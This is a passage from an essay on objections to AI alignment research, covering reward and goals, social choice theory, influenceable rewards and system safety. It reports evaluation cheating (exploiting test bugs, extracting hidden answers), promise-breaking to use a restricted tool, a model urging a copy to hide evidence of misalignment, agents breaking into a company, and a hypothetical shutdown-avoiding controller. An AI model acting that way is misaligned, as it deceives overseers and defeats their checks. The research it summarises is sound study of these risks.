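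Shah himself later came to think goal-directed systems were more likely, because he saw a greater chance that reinforcement learning would lead to AGI. Some defenders of the older argument point to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. But these arguments concern how developers train AI and don't guarantee which goal a system will end up with.

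### Whether reward becomes the goal

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that many of his colleagues had misunderstood what reward does. In a common form of reinforcement learning, after a system takes action $a$ in situation $s$, training changes its parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the system takes that action, $G$ is the return that follows and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the action more likely. A return of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a return of 1, and a negative return makes the action less likely. The system need not observe the reward or know that it exists. Once training ends, developers can delete the reward function and the system will behave as before.

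Turner concluded that reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action, which may have nothing to do with wanting reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

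Turner's claim that reward is not, by definition, a system's goal follows from how training works. He also predicted that trained systems wouldn't come to value reward for its own sake, which evidence could disprove. He has since acknowledged overlooking that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen existing thoughts about reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that pursues reward for its own sake.

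His argument also counts against a common remedy. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarises the plan as capturing what people want in a loss function (a score that training tries to reduce), training the AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about optimising it. Turner thinks each step includes either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, the designer of Wiener's bottle factory could reward profit instead of output and still get a controller that aims at something else. A controller trained on output might also not aim to make as many bottles as possible.

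### What cheating shows about goals

In June 2026 the research organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reported that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

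The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, but rarely did so.

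A model can find an unintended way to score well without valuing the score, so cheating like this does not prove that Turner was wrong, although many people take it as proof. Sol may have learned a habit from coding exercises, or it may aim to make its work look finished. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the model exploited flaws in its instructions or tests 32 to 170 per cent more often after the training. Training clearly matters, but the increase could come from similar exploits during training or from a broader effect of learning to reason.

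Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed a more direct test. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, claiming that the automated grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents claiming the reverse. Then they gave both copies the same task and measured how often each did what the grader supposedly wanted in the first set of documents. If $f$ is that behaviour, their measure is

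$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the developer wants } f$$

In each case the other party wants the opposite. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of about 0, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish without the tool. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. OpenAI also found that o3 and newer models reasoned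 more about how they were being graded as this kind of training went on.

This is better evidence than cheating alone, because it shows that the model's beliefs about the grader changed what it did. It weakens the broad reading of Turner, that models pay no attention to reward. It doesn't refute his narrower prediction, because the test can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model might seek approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. Such a model would have some other goal, which it might pursue once nobody was grading.

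Cheating and reward-seeking can also occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, notes that a model could learn to skip difficult tests without ever thinking about reward, and that a reward-seeker could behave well. A sceptic quoted in the forum discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* goes further and describes the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Opus as an overpowering urge. He finds it nearly impossible to get Opus to act as it would if it were pursuing a goal such as satisfying the user. One reply pointed him to the grader study, but that study covered other models, and following a grader's wishes could also be an urge.

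METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was fairly overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, because the models may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI has already reported attempts by a model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

### From having a goal to seeking control

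Even a system with a goal may not try to take control. The usual argument that it would is that energy, money and computing power help with almost any goal, so a system will try to get as much of them as it can. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they are probably rivals.

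Grace accepts this argument for many systems that maximise a utility function, since such systems take every worthwhile opportunity to increase their utility. But exact maximisation requires too much computation for any physical system. She uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards a goal without maximising anything. They range from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Many useful systems could be much closer to the thermostat. For example, a robot might tidy a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, without looking for new ways to make the house tidy or trying to improve itself.

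Grace also doubts that the market favours extreme maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If strong maximisers tend to cause damage, their users have a reason to buy less extreme systems. She concedes that buyers would probably still choose more agency than is best for society, because some of the damage falls on other people. A bottle factory's owner might tolerate an overzealous controller if the waste goes into somebody else's river.

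Grace also doesn't think a slightly wrong goal must lead to disaster. She argues that people's values differ, so there must be some room for error, and that AI might learn human values as closely as it has learned to draw human faces. Nobody knows how close the match must be to avoid disaster. Grace recognises that this argument fails if a system only pretends to have the intended goal during training, a possibility the grader study couldn't rule out.

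Part of her 2022 account is out of date. She suggested that economic demand might mostly be for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Developers now train and sell models that work on a task for hours. But her main point still stands, because nobody has measured how strongly training pushes systems towards goals, and nobody knows how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a catastrophe. METR reported cheating and concealment by Sol, but not systematic power-seeking.

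### What this means for the main argument

If the agent model describes AI systems badly, the warnings based on it are weaker. MIRI's forecast and the story of a controller that sends false figures to avoid shutdown both depend on a system that pursues its goal in new situations. A system built from narrow habits might not do this, although it could still cause accidents.

The objection also weakens the proposed remedies. Krakovna and colleagues prove which behaviour their extra reward favours, but not what a robot trained on it will try to do. Assistance games have a similar problem, because their guarantees depend on the robot actually maximising the human's reward.

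This objection does not yet make a case for institutions. The twenty factories would kill the fish whether their controllers maximised profit or followed a long list of rules. If utility and reward describe AI systems badly, $S$, the risk that depends on single systems, might be smaller than alignment researchers fear, while $T$, the rest of the risk, stays the same. But the researchers' methods might also reduce $S$ by less than they hope. Neither result would show how well a regulator could reduce $T$.

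## The objection that no single objective can stand for a society

When Ann asks an assistant to plan her week, her own wishes settle what counts as a good plan. They may be inconsistent or hard to work out, but nobody else's wishes compete with them. When a system advises a whole town, no one resident's wishes settle the matter. Its developers could record what every resident wants and still find no ranking of the options that fits all those wishes. Critics who make this objection can accept that AI systems maximise rewards, but they doubt that anyone could write a reward that represents everybody.

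### Three groups and three policies

Suppose the town beside the river asks an AI adviser what to do about the waste from the twenty factories. Policy A is a strict limit, policy B is a charge for every litre, and policy C is compensation for people who fish. The residents belong to three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglers | A | B | C |
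| Shopkeepers | B | C | A |
| Factory workers | C | A | B |

Anglers and workers prefer A to B, anglers and shopkeepers prefer B to C, and shopkeepers and workers prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, so a reward that reproduced the majority's choices would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible.

The developers could still fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts a two-to-one majority when one policy's score exceeds another's by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If A leads B by 0.69 and B leads C by 0.69, then A leads C by 1.39, but to match the residents' choices, C must lead A by 0.69. The best fit gives all three policies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

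Equal scores are defensible, because each policy is one group's first choice, another's second and another's third. But they hide the conflict among residents, two thirds of whom would prefer one particular alternative to whichever policy the adviser recommends. A town whose residents didn't care and tossed coins would produce the same scores. And since the scores are equal, something irrelevant, such as raters' slight preference for longer replies, could decide which policy the adviser recommends.

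### Arrow's theorem and the strength of preferences

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other methods besides majority voting have this kind of problem. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and he set three requirements. If everyone prefers A to B, the group's ranking must put A above B. The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's ranking may always determine the group's. Arrow showed that no rule can meet all three for every set of rankings people might have.

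The theorem covers rules that use only rankings. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that the theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because it assumes that nobody can compare one person's preferences with another's. If a system could measure how strongly each resident feels, it could add up those measurements.

The best theoretical case for adding them up is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Assume that every person and the AI system satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

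$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

So a single objective for the town exists if these assumptions hold, but the theorem doesn't supply the weights. Suppose the anglers' utilities for A, B and C are 10, 1 and 0, the shopkeepers' are 0, 3 and 2, and the workers' are 2, 0 and 3. With equal weights, A wins with 12, against 4 for B and 5 for C. Multiplying the shopkeepers' numbers by ten would leave all their choices the same, even between gambles, but B would then win with 31, against 12 for A and 23 for C. We can't tell from any record of choices which scale is right. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, but to apply them someone must first decide how to compare an angler's loss with a shopkeeper's.

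### Objectives that cover future people

Eckersley is more worried about cases where comparing people's welfare doesn't help. A system that divides doctors' time and money among patients affects how long people live, how well they live and how many children they have. Its objective therefore has to rank populations of different sizes. He draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that several plausible principles for doing this contradict each other. One of the proofs goes roughly as follows:

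1. Start with a million very happy people, each with a welfare of 100.
2. Raise them all to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1, whose lives are just worth living. Everyone who was there before is better off, so this is no worse.
3. Put everyone at 2 instead. If the added group is large enough, this is at least as good, because so many people gain and the result is equal.
4. Raise everyone to 3, which is clearly better.

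It follows that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a million very happy people. But many people also believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. If the million very happy people are such a population, no objective can satisfy all of these principles.

Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't remove the contradiction, because the people giving the feedback hold the conflicting principles. Eckersley proposes that a system should be able to leave some outcomes unranked. He proves that at least two comparisons in such a chain must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the rest of the chain would settle it. Faced with an uncertain comparison, the system could do nothing, ask a person or choose at random, but he finds none of these options ideal.

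The proof concerns extreme comparisons, and most AI systems never have to choose between populations. Eckersley thinks similar conflicts arise among goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but for most of these he offers only a conjecture.

### When all the raters agree

Standard reward learning can also fail when a suitable objective exists. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested it against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow any ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, provided the reward model can express that ranking. They proved that the Bradley–Terry method can fail both requirements when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of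 a reply's features.

To see how a reply that everyone prefers can lose, take two features, detail and caution, measured relative to an average reply. Sixty per cent of raters like both equally. The other 40 per cent dislike detail and don't care about caution. They compare three replies:

| Reply | Detail | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |

The larger group prefers the long reply, then the medium one, then the short one, and the smaller group prefers the reverse. The best fit spaces the three scores evenly, and the only linear reward that does this ignores caution and rewards detail. We then add a near-copy of each reply, and the copy of the short one has a detail of −0.01 and a caution of 0.02. All the raters prefer this copy to the original, some because it is more cautious and the others because it is less detailed. But the fit hardly changes,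 so it still rewards detail and scores the copy below the original.

This is a fault in the fitting method, because other linear rewards would score the copy higher. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) shows how to build linear rewards that meet four. Neither result settles the dispute about the river. No ranking follows all three majorities there, so any scores would satisfy pairwise majority consistency.

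More flexible reward models don't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that polynomials of any fixed degree can also violate Pareto optimality, as can neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. They could guarantee it for linear rewards only with idealised data in which the comparisons cover every direction evenly. They point out that a large group of raters will seldom be unanimous, and think the requirement matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, because a model that violates it could then score a reply above one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

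Other recent work tries to learn from many people without losing their differences. Procaccia and colleagues (2025) reweight the Bradley–Terry fit to limit the influence of near-identical replies, and Kim and colleagues (2025) propose a form of proportional alignment. An earlier method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a random mixture of options instead of a single score. On average, at least half the raters would prefer this mixture to any alternative. In the river town, the method would choose each policy with a probability of one third, which may suit a chatbot's replies better than a town's laws. Developers could also learn a separate reward for each group, which would keep the disagreement visible, but someone would still have to decide how to combine the rewards.

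### What preferences leave out

Ann and Bob might both choose the strict limit over the charge. Ann fishes in the river, while Bob owns a factory that already meets the limit and hopes it will put his competitors out of business. Their choices would look identical in the data. If a cheap filter then allowed every factory to comply, Ann would still want the limit and Bob would lose interest. A reward model trained on their choices couldn't predict this.

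Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are an incomplete record of what people value, because they rank options without giving the reasons. People construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as health or honesty, so a system that learns only the rankings may apply them to new cases in ways those people would reject. Sometimes the reasons don't settle which option is better, as may happen when someone must choose between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) responds to this concern by trying to learn principles for AI from people's reasons and values.

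Adding up many people's preferences brings further problems. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't mean they think it should. If most raters don't notice a form of discrimination, they will outvote those it harms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest remedies such as a veto for copyright holders, or choosing raters from the people a harm affects most. These remedies require someone to decide whose objections count, which can't be worked out from the preference data.

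Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that people often misdescribe current practice. Raters usually apply a standard for a good assistant, judging whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. The researchers propose that the people affected negotiate such standards for each kind of system, so that self-driving cars follow the rules of the road and assistants avoid harming others. This answers part of the objection, because Ann's assistant and Bob's can serve different ends as long as each affects only its owner. The objection is harder to answer for a shared river, where one policy has to apply to everyone.

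### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Legal scholars and economists have long studied a similar problem with contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete but has no terms for a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. People can't foresee every event, writing down every term costs too much, and a court can't verify everything that matters. Designers of reward functions face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect gaps in the reward even when the designers are careful.

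Rewarding only what is easy to measure can make the gaps in an objective worse. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend less time teaching creative problem-solving, and economists have shown that a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if its designers can't reliably reward it for cooperating with other drivers.

Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and social norms help fill them. Suppose a worker does the box-carrying robot's job under a contract that pays her per box and doesn't mention vases. If a vase appears in her path, she walks round it because she knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and because she would feel bad about breaking it. If she did break it and the case went to court, a judge could treat care for the vase as an implied term.

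Krakovna and colleagues try to keep a robot that is moving boxes from breaking a vase by changing its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that a general rule against side effects can cover every case. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients and time is short, perhaps the robot should break the vase. They conjecture that any robust solution must use norms from outside the reward, and that researchers must build AI that can work out what those norms require.

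This argument implies that institutions would still be needed even with a better reward. Alignment researchers would also have more to do, because they would need to build robots that can apply a court's ruling about one vase to the next and that respond to sanctions such as the threat of dismissal.

### Systems that change their judges

The arguments so far treat people's values as fixed while the system learns them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a man dislikes conspiracy videos until a system shows him some. By his original standards, the first video scores −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each later video 100. The second video makes up for the first, and the third brings a gain. A system that looks three or more steps ahead therefore does best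 by changing him, if it maximises

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\theta_t$ is the man's state of mind at step $t$, which determines how he scores the system's action $a_t$ and the change in the world from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose judgement should count, and found a problem with each:

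| Whose judgement counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Can reward the system for changing the person |
| The person at the end | Ignores what the person wanted earlier |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old values, or pursue an ambition that makes the person unhappy |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that |
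| The person at each moment, with no influence on their values allowed | May leave the system able to do very little |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One version of the person that someone selects as correct | Somebody has to make the selection |
| Every possible version, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | Sometimes only doing nothing qualifies |

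These toy models show what a reward would encourage, not how much real systems change people. But the same incentive could affect a whole town. Suppose the adviser is rewarded for the residents' approval and persuades the shopkeepers to adopt the anglers' ranking. Policy A would then beat both others, and the reward model would fit the residents' choices better than before, because the adviser had changed the shopkeepers' preferences. Großmann calls this kind of feedback "performative target shift" and suggests that widespread use of AI could gradually make people more willing to accept AI systems that act on their own.

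### Legislatures face the same results

A town council with the same three groups would do no better than the reward model. If it votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, it ends up with C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the policy. Arrow's theorem dealt with collective choice long before anyone applied it to AI, and Eckersley extends his warning to rigidly rule-based bureaucracies. Politicians and advertisers also try to change the values people judge them by.

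The impossibility results therefore count against anyone who promises a perfect collective ranking, whether by machine or by ballot. Councils make decisions without one. They can offer the anglers compensation in exchange for a weaker limit, protect some rights from majority votes, and reopen a decision after an election. These practices give the losing side a way to object and try again, though they don't refute Arrow's theorem.

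AI developers could borrow some of them, for example by publishing the principles they train on and revising them after complaints. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. People can usually help one another well enough without a theory of whose preferences should count, and they already live with impossibility results about combining preferences.

### Principles from a fair process

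Another reply is to give up the search for a social utility function but keep the idea of a target. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, not to discover the true ones. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed this view in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which proposes aligning AI systems with principles produced by a fair process. They consider both the user's intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless" incomplete as targets, and argue that neither gives enough weight to the need to justify a system's actions to the people affected. For example, an angler downstream of a factory never gave its controller any instructions, but a fair process could give her a say in what the controller may do.

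Residents who can't agree on a river policy may still agree on how to settle the dispute, perhaps by drawing lots. They would also need to decide how much each claim should count. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The claim of a family that lives on fish from the river might then count for more than that of a resident who likes the view.

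The fair-process reply concedes to the critics that neither preference data nor a developer's intentions are enough to supply the target. An institution has to decide who takes part, what makes the process fair and when to repeat it as values change. Großmann objects that this only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. But the new problem may be easier. People who vote for different parties often accept the same election, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a ranking of every outcome.

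Where people don't actually agree on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the ones those people would hypothetically agree to. This would give a lot of power to whoever predicts the agreement. Agreed principles also need interpreting. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to findings that in a substantial part of preference-labelling data, the principles conflict or don't favour either reply. If the town's adviser must be honest and avoid causing panic, someone has to decide how it should report a few dead fish.

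Under this reply, alignment research is still necessary, because somebody has to train the adviser to follow whatever the town agrees on. The company that trains the adviser also might not accept the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that every developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI has incentives not to build it, since even companies with a social mission must raise capital and obey their home governments.

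## The objection that safety belongs to whole systems of people, rules and machines

Even if the river town agrees on its principles and the company trains the adviser to follow them, people could still end up drinking factory waste. The adviser might send its warning to an office that closes at five, or to a manager whose bonus depends on keeping the factories open. System safety, the engineering discipline that deals with such problems, treats safety as a property of a whole system of people, rules and machines, so nobody can establish it by studying the machine alone.

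System safety developed as a discipline in the twentieth century as engineers built more complex systems, and its best-known figure is Nancy Leveson. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI.

### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Leveson's first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Suppose one of the bottle factories empties its waste tank into the river at 2 a.m., when electricity for the pump is cheapest, and the town's waterworks downstream fills its reservoir at 2 a.m. for the same reason. Neither machine is faulty, but together they put waste in the drinking water. If each runs on schedule on 99 per cent of nights, independently of the other, the town takes in waste on about 98 per cent of nights. Making both machines 99.9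 per cent reliable raises that figure to 99.8 per cent.

Suppose the waterworks adds a cheap sensor that keeps the intake shut when it detects waste, but works only nine times in ten. The town then takes in waste on about 10 per cent of nights. The sensor is the least reliable of the three parts, but it does the most for safety because it controls how the other two interact.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives real examples showing that safety depends on more than a tool's accuracy. Wrong weather forecasts rarely endanger a flight, because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A face-recognition system can do more harm as it gets more accurate if its owner uses it to persecute a group. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the usual tools of AI safety, including alignment training, benchmarks, filters and adversarial testing, as all technical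 in scope.

Alignment research goes beyond reliability, though. Leveson traced nearly all serious accidents involving software over two decades to flaws in the requirements rather than coding errors. Wiener's bottle factory had this kind of flaw. Alignment researchers and system safety engineers worry about some of the same mistakes, but they look for them in different places. Someone who studied only the factory's pump, for example, would have no reason to write a requirement about the waterworks.

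### Control structures and hazard analysis

Leveson describes safety as a problem of control. A control structure runs from lawmakers and regulators through companies and their operators down to the machine. Each level sets limits for the one below and receives reports from it. Dobbe lists four things that every controller, human or software, needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate model of the process. The night operator at the waterworks may have the right goal, a valve and a gauge, but lack an accurate model because he wrongly believes that the factories empty their tanks only on Sundays.

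Alignment is mostly about a system's goal. Dobbe's Dutch example shows what can go wrong in other parts of a system. A government system for classifying people by risk played a part in a scandal in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many went deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. Dobbe argues that the system used illegitimate inputs and had no model of what a false accusation does to a family. Including those effects would have led to safeguards such as a proper way to contest an accusation, which is a rule for officials rather than a change to the algorithm.

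To find such gaps before an accident, engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Leveson developed. It has four steps:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.
2. Draw the control structure, with its instructions and reports.
3. For each instruction, ask how it could be unsafe.
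4. Work out why somebody or something might give an unsafe instruction, or fail to carry out a safe one.

In the river town, the loss is illness from drinking water, and the hazard is an open intake while waste flows past. Here is how the third and fourth steps might go for one instruction, closing the intake:

| What goes wrong | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the instruction | The intake stays open all night | The factory changed its schedule and told nobody |
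| The instruction itself does harm | The operator closes the intake during a fire and the hydrants run dry | The alarm doesn't show how much water is left |
| It comes too late | Waste has already entered the reservoir | The factory emails its warning to an empty office |
| It ends too soon | The operator reopens the intake while waste is still passing | A manager wants the reservoir full by morning |

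Each cause suggests a requirement, such as a telephone line that someone answers at night. Testing the factory's controller would reveal none of these causes.

The last row illustrates another of Leveson's lessons, that operators' errors are a product of their surroundings. In the 2018 Uber crash, the test driver was looking at her phone. US investigators called her conduct the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and too little effort to counter the complacency that automation encourages.

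### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives a detailed account, although the committee's Democratic staff wrote it without the Republicans. Both crashes involved MCAS, a new function in the flight control computer. It could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

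In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air plane. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser with two switches. The crew landed safely, but the captain's log entry didn't mention the switches. The following day, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while a different crew fought it. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people aboard.

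Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the first crash, yet it relied on them to handle a malfunction. In preliminary findings quoted by Good Morning America, the committee said Boeing should have classed MCAS as safety-critical, and accused the company of playing down how new the system was to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and keep to its production schedule.

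The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX as a variant of a design from 1967. It also let Boeing employees perform some certification tasks, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

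| Level | What it controlled | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Certification | It relied on Boeing's employees and overruled its own experts |
| Boeing's management | Design, manuals and training | It withheld information and put the schedule first |
| Pilots | The aircraft | They lacked information they needed to diagnose the fault |
| MCAS | The stabiliser | It acted on a single sensor |

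A program that compared the two sensors and switched MCAS off when they disagreed would probably have prevented both crashes. But this fix doesn't address how a design that depended on one sensor passed every review, or why one crew's solution never reached the next crew. Another flaw could have been missed for the same reasons. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant plane could crash twice, the regulations needed fixing. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, had earlier denied that the system was broken, though he saw room for improvement.

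The case fits the critics' argument imperfectly. A sensor failed, so this wasn't an accident in which every part worked. Aviation also had most of what critics want for AI, including an expert regulator, mandatory certification and a strong tradition of reporting problems. The crashes show how much safety depends on these institutions, but also that competition can weaken them. Leveson predicts this in her sixth lesson, that systems drift towards higher risk. Her predecessor Jens Rasmussen found that safety defences are especially likely to decay when pressure to save money dominates.

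### Whether "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction

In January 2025, 96 experts published the first *International AI Safety Report*, on general-purpose AI. Within about a week, Dobbe replied that its definition of a system, as AI models plus components such as interfaces and content filters, leaves out users and the rules they work under. Someone who accepts that definition will look for a better filter and may never consider a training requirement or a ban. Dobbe also thought the report mistook safety for the reliability of a model's outputs.

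Dobbe also disliked the phrase "unintended harm". He argued that developers who know their model sometimes malfunctions can foresee that a layperson will trust it at the wrong moment, so they should take responsibility for preventing the harm. He warned against making the user a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure she could hardly have prevented.

Dobbe's most general criticism draws on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Programmers can always add another function, because software isn't limited by the strength of its materials as a bridge is. When a function causes trouble, a company under pressure adds a patch instead of redesigning the system. The only limit left is what people can understand, and nobody fully understands a large language model. Dobbe sees reinforcement learning from human feedback as one more layer that developers add to a model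 they take as given. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

He is right that nobody can certify a model as safe for every possible use, but the same is true of electricity. Societies made electricity fairly safe with fuses, insulation, wiring rules and trained electricians, and inspectors approve particular appliances and buildings, not electricity in general. If having many uses kept a technology from being safe, then electricity, steel and ordinary computers couldn't be safe either. A more reasonable conclusion is that regulators should approve AI for particular uses and under particular conditions.

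Engineers can predict how electricity will behave in a kitchen they have never seen far better than anyone can predict how a language model will behave in a new setting. This important difference supports a stronger version of Dobbe's claim, that general-purpose AI is too hard to understand for work where mistakes can kill. But his own lesson about reliability counts against it. If pilots can fly safely with forecasts that are sometimes wrong, a hospital might safely use a model it doesn't understand, as long as something else catches the errors.

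Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review protects nobody if the reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. People also come to rely too much on a system after it gives a run of good answers. The paper offers a framework but does not measure how often these problems occur.

Dobbe's recommendation is milder than his slogan, since he would choose a simpler model built for the job for many safety-critical uses. His opponents are also less narrow than he sometimes implies. He acknowledges that the *International AI Safety Report* mentions system safety and competitive pressure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which covers only technical research, calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient.

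### Hazard analyses of AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind left most mistakes by AI systems to ordinary safety engineering, but it isn't clear that developers are doing it. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but that none described a systematic way of finding hazards.

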